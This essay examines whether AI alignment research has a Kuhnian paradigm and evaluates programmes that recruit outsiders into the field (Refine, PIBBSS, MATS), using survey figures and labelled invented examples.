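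The evidence from journals is mixed. Sharkey and colleagues published their list in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that covers all of machine learning. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in agent foundations, publishes most of his work on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The field had a textbook by 2024. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on extinction-level risks from AI, describes the subject as maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous discipline.

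Journals and textbooks are weak evidence of a paradigm in a young field, though. Kuhn also exempted medicine, technology and law from the link between such publications and a paradigm because these fields exist mainly to meet a social need, and alignment could well belong with them.

How researchers write is perhaps better evidence of whether their field has a paradigm. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), Wentworth tells newcomers to explain their intuitions and give lots of examples, because readers with other backgrounds will skip dense mathematics. He points out that Newton's predecessors in optics had to do the same. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can usually write for people who already know their methods.

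### The case for calling it preparadigmatic

Wentworth argues that alignment researchers lack the right questions as well as the answers. He calls alignment "largely a problem which hasn't happened yet", involving technology that nobody has invented, so choosing how to frame the problem is a central part of the job. He thinks this requires people who aren't committed to the strategies of senior researchers and existing organisations.

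That is very close to Kuhn's reason for expecting newcomers to do well, but without a shared paradigm, that reason applies only if senior researchers are strongly attached to their schools or share assumptions they don't notice.

Wentworth's claim also differs from a complaint about incentives. *Paradigm-building from first principles* contrasts it with the view of Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder of the field, who worried that the constraints and cultures of many institutions keep them from the most important questions. Wentworth and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early non-profit in agent foundations, say that these institutions don't even have the right tools, which better incentives would not supply.

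The best evidence for Wentworth's position is that competent people in the field disagree about what would count as progress. They still disagreed in late 2024, when he wrote *The Field of AI Alignment*, but he had lost hope that the disagreement would end well. He saw "some degree of paradigm formation", but around the wrong problems. He argued that most researchers were like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that's where he can see.

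He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on have been compromised. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for another subject. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, gets some small results and stays, with his funders' approval. Neither has been foolish, but the field ends up with more people like Bob.

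This could happen quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones, and that each year 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second give up. After three years about 3 people remain on the hard problems and 26 on the easy ones, so about nine-tenths of those left appear to agree about what matters. As in the model of false paradigms, a majority can form without anybody showing that its approach is better.

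But a healthy field would produce the same figures if the hard problems were hopeless or badly posed. Wentworth grants that the easy things might be the right ones to work on, but he largely assumes they aren't. In a review beneath the essay, a critic replies that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible attention to problems people can solve. The selection argument is therefore a reason to distrust agreement in the field, but it doesn't show that the majority is wrong.

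### A paradigm borrowed from neuroscience

Lee Sharkey, who led the work on the list of open problems, thinks mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) traces it to computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of how networks of simple units process information. Interpretability researchers took most of their methods from these fields, as well as the idea that a network represents things and can spread one representation over many neurons. For example, they look for the inputs that make an artificial neuron respond most strongly, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with neurons in the visual cortex in 1959.

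Within this paradigm, Sharkey describes two smaller ones, which he calls waves. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that parts of a network respond to recognisable things, and towards the end they emphasised features and the circuits that connect them. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

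A network with two neurons can represent three features by giving each feature its own pattern of activity:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The first neuron changes its activity for all three features, so it doesn't stand for any one of them. The two neurons' readings together still identify a feature that occurs alone. But if all three features occur together, their patterns add up to (0, 0), the same reading as when none occurs. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at a time.

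The second wave, from 2022, used this to recover the features. Researchers describe the network's activity x as a sum

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where the patterns d are the candidate features, n is usually larger than the number of neurons, and most of the amounts a are zero. They choose the patterns and amounts to make

|x − Σaᵢdᵢ|² + λΣ|aᵢ|

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor match, and the second penalises using many features at once. Versions of this method differ, but the trade-off is the same.

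By June 2025 Sharkey thought the second wave was in crisis. A larger set of candidate features can split what a smaller set treated as one feature, so it's unclear which set, if either, shows the network's real parts. Researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and the method had given mixed results on practical tasks. Sharkey prefers to break down the network's weights (the numbers that determine how its neurons affect one another) instead of its activity. He says this approach isn't yet reliable enough to start a third wave.

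If he's right, interpretability resembles the mature fields that Kuhn wrote about, and newcomers could have an advantage for Kuhn's reason. But Sharkey's history better supports the explanation that newcomers bring ideas from other fields. Neuroscientists had known about neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998, and had published the second wave's main method in 1996. Interpretability researchers emphasised the problem in 2018 and took up the method around 2022. A neuroscientist who joined them in 2018 might have saved them several years, even while sharing their paradigm.

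Sharkey wrote this history after researchers had found out which old ideas were useful. Neuroscience contains many other methods, and a newcomer in 2018 could have brought the wrong one. He concedes that his conclusion depends on treating interpretability as a branch of neuroscience. As a branch of machine learning, it could fairly count as preparadigmatic, since interpretability researchers still have to persuade other machine-learning researchers that their facts and methods are sound.

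Others in the specialty are less convinced that it has a real paradigm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that people often call it preparadigmatic and that critics question whether its methods are sound. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* discusses a thought experiment in which popular interpretability techniques are applied to a microprocessor. If the techniques can't explain a chip that engineers designed, there is little reason to trust their results on a neural network, which nobody designed. This argument is compatible with most of what Sharkey says, because a field can have a paradigm that doesn't work very well.

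The crisis may also be milder than Sharkey suggests. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes rapid technical progress and a growing number of successes, alongside scepticism and even dismissal from others. Scepticism from outside the field isn't a crisis in Kuhn's sense, and Sharkey agrees that some specialists still have confidence in the second wave.

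### Alignment as ordinary machine learning

A third view is that alignment researchers already share a paradigm with everyone else who trains neural networks. In this paradigm, researchers propose a change to the training, measure its effect, and keep it if it helps. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) predicts that people will align AI systems this way, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and rough intuitions, with little help from sophisticated theory.

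Publication records offer some support. Roytburg and Miller searched the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences, nine of which cover machine learning or language processing in general. They classified 2,874 of the 102,329 papers as purely about safety. Their definition is broad, so many of these papers have little to do with the theories that interest Wentworth. Still, reviewers from the wider field evidently know how to judge much safety research.

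The main objection is that a method may work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. A researcher can run a standard experiment, get a clear result and still have no agreed way to tell whether it will hold for a system that doesn't exist yet. The same paper can therefore be normal science as machine learning but preparadigmatic as alignment research. Wentworth's 2021 remark about technology nobody had invented applies less now that researchers have fairly capable AI systems to study, but the same problem arises with each more capable system.

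If alignment is machine learning, a physicist who moves into it has to learn a mature field, and someone who has trained neural networks for five years is not an outsider, even if they have read nothing about alignment.

### Whether Kuhn's scheme fits

The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa thinks that his colleagues overrate Kuhn's framework. Kuhn's evidence was mainly a set of case studies, and Kwa wants terms like "paradigm" defined precisely enough to test the theory on data since the 1960s. He also thinks that alignment differs from the sciences Kuhn described because it aims to build a particular thing. Physicists can disagree about what counts as an explanation, whereas alignment researchers, he says, mostly agree about what they want and are confused about how to get it. They might therefore learn more from complex engineering projects, such as the Apollo programme, than from the history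 of optics.

Kuhn's exemption for technology and the agreement on problems both give Kwa some support, but agreement about ends may be limited. Roytburg and Miller found that people working on AI safety and those working on AI ethics disagree about what alignment ought to mean. The safety side tends to ask how people can keep control of a system, while the ethics side asks whose interests it serves. Even researchers who want a superintelligent system that is good for humanity would have to settle much of what "good" means.

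Kwa also objects to the advice people draw from the word "preparadigmatic". Wentworth tells newcomers to spend a lot of time explaining their approach, because such discussion helps create a paradigm. Kwa answers that a paradigm wins by solving problems that rival groups already consider important, and he recommends finding those problems and attacking them with one's own methods. His reading of Kuhn is the better one, and Franklin's success with the Leyden jar is a good example of a paradigm winning this way. In practice a newcomer may need to do both, because rival groups may not recognise the solution without an explanation.

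Kwa accepts that Kuhn's scheme suits interpretability better than the rest of alignment, since interpretability researchers have real systems to observe. He also expects any future theory of AI agents to look more like biology than physics, with a lot of detail and few elegant laws. If so, alignment may never become highly codified, and newcomers will still have to learn it piece by piece.

### How many incumbents there are

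People who consider alignment a young field often assume that it has few incumbents. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference work, puts the number of full-time technical researchers in 2025 at about 600, with about 500 more people in governance and policy. These figures come from a count of organisations that explicitly work on AI safety. Many of the entries are estimates, but sorting the technical ones by subject shows roughly how researchers are distributed across the field.

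| Kind of work | Full-time researchers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | about 120 |
| Evaluating AI systems for dangerous behaviour | about 100 |
| Safety of language models | about 80 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Everything else, much of it mixed experimental work | about 310 |

About 130 of these people worked in university groups, 90 at large AI companies and 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute. Most of the rest were at non-profits and start-ups.

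The count is too low because it leaves out researchers whose employers don't describe their work as AI safety, as well as many Chinese groups. At one university centre, a member estimated 18 technical researchers where the count had 10. EA Crux Project also cites an estimate of "several thousand people" from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which includes more people inside companies and universities. In conference records, Roytburg and Miller found 1,233 authors who had published at least two papers, all purely about safety, and another 2,328 who had worked on both safety and ethics, though some of them will have since left the field.

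Kuhn put the size of a scientific community at perhaps a hundred people. By that standard, interpretability already has enough established researchers to form one, while agent foundations has hardly any. It had about ten more before MIRI's research in the area ended in 2024. In a specialty this small, people can mistake one organisation's opinion for the view of the whole field. One reader commented on Wentworth's 2024 essay that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed.

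Few incumbents have been in the field long. The number of technical researchers grew by about 21 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.77 over three years. Even if nobody left, about 44 per cent of them would have arrived within the past three years. To match the ratio of 3.9 in the earlier invented example, these newcomers would have to make about three-quarters of the important contributions. The growth figure also doesn't separate beginners from outsiders.

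### Money and mentors

In a 2021 post, Wentworth called the Long-Term Future Fund, a small charitable fund, the best source of money for independent researchers. He reports a fund manager's rough account that some grantees had written an unusually clear application, some had a reference from a person the managers trusted, and others had already posted good work online. Outsiders without contacts could therefore get grants, but they usually had to write for the same forums as the incumbents. A commenter on the post, also an independent researcher, warns that good new ideas may attract little interest on those forums because some regulars prefer particular problems and styles.

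Wentworth didn't think funders insisted on agreement. He and Evan Hubinger, who evaluated grant applications, speculated that they would rank applicants very differently but mostly agree on who deserved money at all. Money was plentiful, so a project only had to be valuable on one plausible view. This protects unusual work while funds last. When they run short, funding starts to depend on how applicants are ranked, and therefore on which school of thought the evaluator belongs to.

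More recent figures are less complete. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million in 2024, though it relies on other people's estimates. One reader of the AI publication Transformer says that a £15 million grant round linked to Britain's AI Security Institute could pay for only half of the projects its organisers wanted to fund. *Abstract advice* says that the most important problems tend to be hard to explain, so people working on them have more trouble getting money, jobs and mentors. That would hurt both incumbents and outsiders, but outsiders have fewer people to vouch for them.

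### Evidence of insularity

Transformer argued that researchers worried about existential risk from AI had escaped academia's faults by building their own institutions, and had perhaps lost some of its strengths. Its readers disagreed about how true this was. One who runs a training programme thought that people focus too much on fast progress within the existing paradigm and spend too little time checking assumptions. Another said that most participants in MATS, a large mentoring programme, publish at a main conference. A third thought the criticism was a few years out of date, since organisations that once recruited mainly from a few online communities now advertise widely. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of how alignment compares with other fields, where people also tend to know and cite one another.

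Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They mapped co-authorship among 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors.

It seems odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but the arithmetic works if there are only two groups. For every 73.5 collaborations between safety authors there are 26.5 across the divide, and therefore about 56.8 between ethics authors. The share within groups is then

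(73.5 + 56.8) / (73.5 + 56.8 + 26.5) = 83.1%

This leaves no room for a third group, yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network had worked on both subjects. The calculation must have either left them out or assigned each of them to a side, and both would make the divide look larger than it is. If it left them out, random pairing among the remaining authors would give a figure of about 51 per cent rather than 83.1, so the preference for one's own side is still substantial.

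Other results in the study are weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from how scientists generally collaborate. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics authors can reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels, a real but modest gap.

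None of this shows how isolated safety researchers are from physics, biology or the rest of machine learning, and that isolation matters most for outsiders. The study also excludes work that appeared only on forums or as preprints, so it misses the people most likely to be insular.

### Young parts, mature parts and shared mistakes

Agent foundations looks preparadigmatic in almost every respect, except that its researchers agree on which problems to solve. It has so few incumbents that nobody could measure an outsider advantage there. Interpretability looks more like a small mature specialty in trouble, because its researchers share methods but there are growing doubts about what those methods reveal. Training and testing language models looks like normal science within machine learning when the question concerns systems that people can test. Predicting the behaviour of much more capable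 systems remains preparadigmatic, whoever attempts it.

Outsiders could also add more if incumbents tend to make the same mistakes, and incumbents' backgrounds are fairly similar. Wentworth describes the usual background as programming, some machine learning and a habit of reading the blog Astral Codex Ten. He warns newcomers who share it that somebody has probably already had their new idea, and he would like to recruit physicists instead. He also says that many people would be surprised to meet an alignment researcher who hadn't read the Sequences, a long series of essays on LessWrong. Shared reading makes it easier for researchers to talk to each other, but it could also give rival schools the same blind spots.

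One candidate is the idea that a reward or utility function, which gives each outcome a score, describes human preferences well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds this assumption behind much of the field, including worries about deceptive AI systems, which researchers typically describe as a mismatch between the function a system has learned and the one people intended. Suppose that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent this, because it would need

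r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)

It is debatable whether such cases matter much in practice. But if the assumption is badly wrong, the theorists and the people who train language models could both be wrong.

Neuroscientists mostly study the activity of neurons, and Sharkey suspects this is partly because the strength of connections in a living brain is so hard to measure. In an artificial network, anyone with access to the model can read the exact strength of every connection, so interpretability researchers who copied the emphasis on activity may have inherited a limitation that no longer applied to them.

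In both examples, people already working on alignment noticed the problem. Critics of the assumption about preferences had been writing since at least 2018, and Sharkey is as much an incumbent as anyone in his specialty. Outsiders might still find shared mistakes that incumbents have missed, but we can't infer how many from the known ones.

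## Recruiting outsiders into AI alignment

If alignment researchers share mistakes they can't see, one remedy is to recruit people with different training. Since 2022, two small programmes have tried something like this. Refine looked for unusual thinkers, and PIBBSS recruits from sciences that study brains, organisms and societies. MATS, a much larger mentoring programme, is a useful comparison because recruiting outsiders has never been its main aim.

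### Refine

Conjecture, an AI safety company, hosted Refine from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Its staff thought that the field needed many more conceptual approaches, and that the available mentoring steered newcomers towards the few that already existed. Refine was meant to give participants a little teaching and a lot of feedback on their own ideas.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser says he wanted researchers with "their own radically different agendas". He judged that none of the five participants met that standard. Two were pursuing their own research, but it wasn't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before starting.

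He was pleased with much of the rest. The participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply. Some participants had already been working in alignment.

The organiser thought he had looked for unusual people in the wrong places. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supplied many alignment researchers. The applicants were therefore similar, and he saw no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. Refine's result is weak evidence about outsiders because it recruited so few people from far outside the field.

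Five people are also too few to show much. If each had a one in five chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be very high, all five would still fail about a third of the time. Five failures would be surprising only if each person's chance of success were above about 45 per cent. One observer who had discussed Refine with the organiser thought his standard was harsh, since even a perfect programme would seldom produce a new direction, and that three months was clearly too short.

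The organiser did not run a second cohort. He had come to distrust the goal of recruiting people to invent new directions, because it leaves somebody else to work out what solving alignment requires. He preferred to work on that question himself.

### PIBBSS

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a fellowship in which fellows spend about three months on a project that connects their own field with AI safety, usually with a mentor who already works on alignment. The organisation that runs it was also called PIBBSS but is now called PrincInt, short for Principles of Intelligence.

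PIBBSS's first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. By its rough count, five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. The fellows first spent six weeks reading about AI risk together.

The organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. They believed the fellowship made a significant difference to twelve, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

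Some of the fellows' ideas were hard to use. Applying evolutionary biology to the training of AI systems, for example, required new concepts and more machine learning than the fellows knew. Many also aimed for papers because they had academic careers to consider, so they had less to show by the end of the summer. Fellows with little research experience struggled most, and the organisers decided to admit fewer of them. This is modest evidence that trained outsiders do better than beginners, at least in a programme that requires fairly independent work.

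The 18 fellows of 2023 had, on average, about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows. In *Retrospective*, their account of that year, Nora and Dusan were considerably more excited about the research than they had been in 2022. But they had also introduced regular written reports and a six-week residency in Prague, so the fellows' experience may not be the reason.

That cohort included Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, who proposed using strict liability and punitive damages to make AI developers bear the cost of uninsurable risks. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, looked for abilities that appear only when many language models work together. Another fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience don't transfer directly to interpretability, and that some may be useless there.

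PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 describes a smaller cohort of 12, whose fellows were more senior on average and had more work nearly ready to publish. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied the features that interpretability researchers extract from a network's activity. He found that these features don't occur independently, which challenged a basic assumption about the method. Six of eight mentors rated their projects' outcomes at least 7 out of 10. One described work from the cohort as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". That is a respectable result for a summer, but a paper at that level adds to a specialty without changing its direction.

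The 2024 fellows also worked more on current machine learning, and the organisers wanted a better balance of subjects the following year. Outsiders who spend three months in an office full of alignment researchers may well become more useful to those researchers and more like them.

By mid-2026 PIBBSS had more than 73 alumni, some of them at Anthropic, Google, the British government's AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard. PIBBSS doesn't report what share still work on alignment. A cohort of about 20 is due to start in Cape Town in November 2026. Applicants apply in writing and then go through several interviews, in which they develop a project and find a mentor. The list of relevant fields now includes linguistics and media studies, perhaps because the organisers had trouble attracting social theorists in 2022. On LessWrong, clem acs agreed with a request that PIBBSS publish how it selects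 applicants, which would make its results easier to interpret.

### MATS

MATS has had far more participants, with 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years, according to a notice for its summer 2026 programme. The notice also lists more than 150 papers co-written by fellows, with over 7,400 citations. It puts the share of alumni working in AI safety or security at about 80 per cent, and the share who had co-founded organisations in the area at around 10 per cent. In an earlier notice, MATS gave the same percentages only for people who had finished before 2025.

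More detailed figures come from an older MATS survey, which 72 alumni of the first four programmes answered in 2024, 46 per cent of those it could have reached. Of the 72, 78 per cent were doing alignment research, either in a job or internship (49 per cent) or independently (29 per cent). The true figure could range from about 36 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to about 90 per cent, if they had all stayed. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer, so the true figure may be somewhat below 78 per cent.

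MATS also followed 36 scholars who stayed for an extension after the spring 2024 programme. Three-quarters of them published something, counting forum posts and code. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety, and 17 per cent hadn't found a job.

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers, according to an unsigned analysis of its selection (2026). A companion page, *Are the composite weights right?*, gives the formula for ranking applicants to the experimental projects:

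score = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

R stands for research skills, T for technical skills and S for soft skills. The multiplier m is 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. If R ran from 0 to 10, an applicant with distant experience and an R of 10 would get the same credit as one with directly relevant experience and an R of 6.

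Other multipliers hardly improved the formula's predictions. But the test measured how well the score predicted which applicants the mentors would want, not how well those applicants would do. If mentors underrate applicants from distant fields, a score that predicts the mentors' choices will be too low for those applicants too.

Later performance is much harder to predict. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them, perhaps partly because most fellows had done well on the test and their scores varied little. Still, a small difference in application scores is a poor reason to turn an outsider away, and MATS invites technical researchers with no background in machine learning.

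### No comparison groups

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes, including MATS and PIBBSS, for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). None had published a comparison group. Refine wasn't among the 17, but its organiser doesn't report one either. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had evaluated MATS in detail several times without publishing the evaluations, so better evidence may exist.

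Without a comparison group, it's hard to know what the programmes changed. In a MATS survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen might have gone into alignment without the programme.

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with applicants who narrowly missed. Their scores are nearly the same, so large differences in their later work would probably come from the programme. One cohort is too small for this, but several programmes could pool their records.

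If programmes also recorded each applicant's previous field, they could compare outsiders with insiders. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of admitted insiders later work in alignment, against 65 per cent of insiders who just missed admission. For outsiders, the figures are 60 and 20 per cent. Admitted outsiders have a lower placement rate, but admission raises their chance of working in alignment by 40 percentage points, compared with 15 for insiders. A programme that selected people to achieve a high placement rate would therefore favour insiders, even though it helps them less.

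Even this would measure careers rather than discoveries. A comparison near the cut-off also provides little information about the strongest applicants, who may matter most. One commenter who rates applicants for ML4Good, another training programme, thought the best three of 15 participants often had more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

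### The case for physicists

In his December 2024 essay, Wentworth compared most alignment researchers to a drunk searching under a streetlight. As a remedy, he proposed recruiting physicists at about the postdoctoral level.

Wentworth reasoned that people settle for easy problems when they can't see how to start on the hard ones. People usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand and borrowing the tools that worked there. Physicists have learned a great deal of applied mathematics, so they have more tools to borrow. He told a critic that this mattered more to him than their raw intelligence, though he wanted that too.

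This is the argument from imported ideas, and it doesn't require physicists to be free of anybody's assumptions. But Wentworth also thinks that people can get most of this broad technical knowledge by studying on their own, if they can stay motivated, which weakens the argument because incumbents could get it too. The physicists' advantage would then be that they had already done the studying. That would help when time is short, but the advantage would shrink if incumbents studied harder. It would last longer if it came from physicists' practice at recognising similar problems.

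The critic doubted that the hard parts of alignment need a physicist's kind of ability, and thought that work without a paradigm takes originality, good judgement about what makes sense, and a willingness to stay confused for years with nothing to publish. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up several times. The critic advised against putting physics postdocs in a room and hoping for progress, and thought the Sequences had recruited better people because readers suited to the work selected themselves.

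That may be true of temperament, but this approach recruits people who have all read the same essays, which is how a field comes to share blind spots. Another participant pointed out that the critic had mentioned only successes. We don't hear about the many people who are obsessed with a problem for ten years and get nowhere.

A third preferred to recruit people trained in both philosophy and a technical subject, but admitted that this idea might be as narrow as Wentworth's. People who give this sort of advice seem to recommend people like themselves.

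Physicists have a mixed record outside physics, as Gamow's work on the genetic code and Kelvin's estimate of the earth's age show. PIBBSS has recruited some physicists, but its accounts don't compare fellows by discipline, so they don't show whether physicists did better in alignment than neuroscientists or philosophers.

### The same first ideas

Wentworth also wrote in 2022 that most people who come to alignment start with the same few bad ideas, which weakens the case for recruiting beginners.

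Newcomers to a problem tend to have the same first ideas, because they usually start with what would occur to any intelligent adult with no special knowledge of it. Someone who hears that a powerful AI system might be dangerous will often suggest disconnecting it from the internet, or having a second AI system watch the first. Experts in nearby subjects do this too. One reader of Wentworth's 2024 essay complained that machine-learning researchers kept confidently offering him points he had read on LessWrong a decade before.

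The recruits in March's model could improve what an organisation knew because their beliefs were random and so independent of each other. Real beginners lack the incumbents' assumptions but share assumptions with other beginners. Suppose that of 100 newcomers, 80 start with one of five common ideas and 20 start with an idea nobody else has. The field gets 25 ideas, but it had probably already heard the five common ones. Another 100 like them would add only 20 more, and somebody would have to read all 100 proposals to find them.

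Funders sometimes compare alignment research to venture capital, where one great success pays for many failures. The comparison works only if the researchers pursue different ideas, since a hundred people pursuing the same bad idea will all fail.

Wentworth's judgment that newcomers' ideas are bad was an impression, and nobody seems to have counted those ideas. Wentworth is also an incumbent, and if incumbents share a mistake, they could be wrong to dismiss something that newcomers keep suggesting.

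Newcomers can also move past their first ideas. Refine's organiser concluded that he should have had participants look for flaws in existing proposals from the start, so that they got past the common ideas sooner. This carries some risk of teaching them the incumbents' opinions along with the objections. In the earlier ten-question example, a newcomer did best after learning some, but not all, of what the incumbents believed. An outsider from a distant field may do better here than a beginner, because once the obvious ideas have failed, the outsider can draw on that field for new ones.

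### Average results and the spread around them

A programme that wants dependable work should care about how well its recruits do on average. If it wants rare breakthroughs, it should also care how much their results vary. In the earlier invented example, a breakthrough is a result above 3. Outsiders had a lower mean than insiders (−0.5 against 0) but a higher standard deviation (1.5 against 1), which made them about seven times as likely to have a breakthrough. If their standard deviation were also 1, they would be only about one sixth as likely as insiders to have one.

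If outsiders' mean is lower by d and a breakthrough is a result above T, the two groups do equally well when the outsiders' standard deviation is

σ = 1 + d/T

With d = 0.5 and T = 3, this comes to about 1.17, so outsiders are the better bet only if their standard deviation is higher than that. For a more ordinary success, with T = 1, it would have to be higher than 1.5. The rarer the success a programme is looking for, the less extra variation outsiders need to make up for their lower average.

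Greater spread also produces more very bad results. With a standard deviation of 1.5, about one outsider in 21 falls below −3, compared with one insider in 740. A bad result hardly matters if it is a wasted summer, but it matters much more if it is a plausible mistake that the field has no test to catch.

Outsiders also take up mentors' time, and other researchers may overlook their successes. Suppose an outsider needs twice as much mentoring as an insider, and that researchers notice nine out of ten breakthroughs by insiders but only three out of ten by outsiders.

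| Outsiders' results relative to insiders' (invented figures) | Outsiders' standard deviation 1.5 | Outsiders' standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs per person | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| Breakthroughs per hour of mentoring | 3.6 | 0.09 |
| Breakthroughs noticed per hour of mentoring | 1.2 | 0.03 |

The sevenfold advantage has nearly disappeared by the last row, although the outsiders are just as good. A programme might get more from outsiders by helping others understand their work than by finding better outsiders.

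Mentors seem to be scarce. Kidd describes them as MATS's main client and says strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. They volunteer their time, and the best ones want only the best applicants. Weronika Żurek, in a review that Thomas-Walters cites, lists senior mentors among the field's shortages and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. The field had perhaps 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, by one narrow count.

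There is also some evidence that talent is hard to recognise early. A senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers, then rated them again later in light of how they had done. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If a senior researcher misjudged the best two out of 60, others will presumably miss some good outsiders, whose work is less familiar.

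Nobody knows how widely outsiders' results vary in alignment, and the programmes are too small to show it. Even if outsiders had the sevenfold advantage in the example, the 73 alumni of PIBBSS would have about an even chance of producing no breakthrough. MATS's 446 fellows would have about the same chance of producing none if they performed like the insiders.

### Whom to recruit, and how

Broad recruitment accepts promising people from any field, so recruiters don't have to guess which field will turn out to be useful. This is attractive when nobody agrees on the problem. But an open invitation reaches only people who see it, and Refine's went mainly to the usual communities. A broad programme also needs a way to compare a biologist with a programmer. If the judges all come from one field, they may mark applicants down for doing work unlike their own.

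Recruiters who select by discipline have a reason to expect something specific from each person. A neuroscientist knows how people have studied biological neural networks, and a lawyer knows how courts assign blame for accidents. Choosing the disciplines is difficult. Ten physicists may bring much the same tools, so the tenth adds less than the first. PIBBSS's mixture of fields guards against this better than Wentworth's proposal does, but the mixture gives up some depth, because ten physicists could check each other's mathematics.

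The third possibility is to pair each outsider with someone who knows alignment. Delbrück had Ellis to teach him about phage, and most of PIBBSS's fellows have a mentor. Mentors say they learn too. One mentor in the survey that Nora and Dusan quote learned a theorem that a fellow had proved about when an agent will keep endorsing its own way of making decisions. Pairing can be combined with selecting outsiders by discipline, and Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) describes a fellowship, run jointly with PrincInt, that offers individual mentoring.

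A partner can't guarantee success, since the pivot penalty persisted even among researchers with new co-authors. The partner may also steer the outsider towards familiar questions, which was Refine's complaint about mentoring. PIBBSS has let a few fellows work without mentors when it had good evidence that they could, and Nora and Dusan thought this went well in 2023. A participant in the first MATS programme, in 2021–22, thought it was more open-ended and more focused on diversity than the later ones, which were closer to apprenticeships.

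Pairing could start with a workshop visit instead of a three-month commitment. An academic from another discipline, who admitted to wanting such an invitation, suggested that alignment workshops reserve a few places for senior researchers from other fields. A good conversation there would help both sides decide whether to work together, and a guest with nothing useful to say would waste only one place for a few days.

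Screening outsiders before mentoring them saves time only if mentors can judge them well. Suppose that 50 outsiders are interested, five have a method that suits the field, and a full fellowship takes 60 hours of a mentor's time. Mentoring all 50 takes 3,000 hours, or 600 for each suitable outsider. If mentors instead talk to everyone for two hours and then choose ten, they spend 700 hours. That is 175 hours per suitable outsider if four of the ten are suitable, but 700 if only one is, which is worse than mentoring everyone.

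The conversation therefore has to be about something specific. When a mentor explains exactly what is wrong with a proposal, an outsider has a chance to recognise a familiar problem, as outsiders had with the problems posted in the contests. A general talk about the importance of AI risk is less likely to give them that chance.

### Specified problems and automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do alignment research. These systems could take over some tasks much sooner than others, which affects whom to recruit. Problems are easiest to hand over when someone has already stated them clearly and found a reliable way to test the answers.

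Suppose a project now takes people 20 days to specify, 60 days to carry out and 20 days to check. If AI systems took over all of the middle part, the same people could finish at most two and a half times as many projects, because each would still need 40 days of their work. To go any faster, the field would need more people who are good at deciding what to ask and whether to believe the answer, however cheap the AI systems became.

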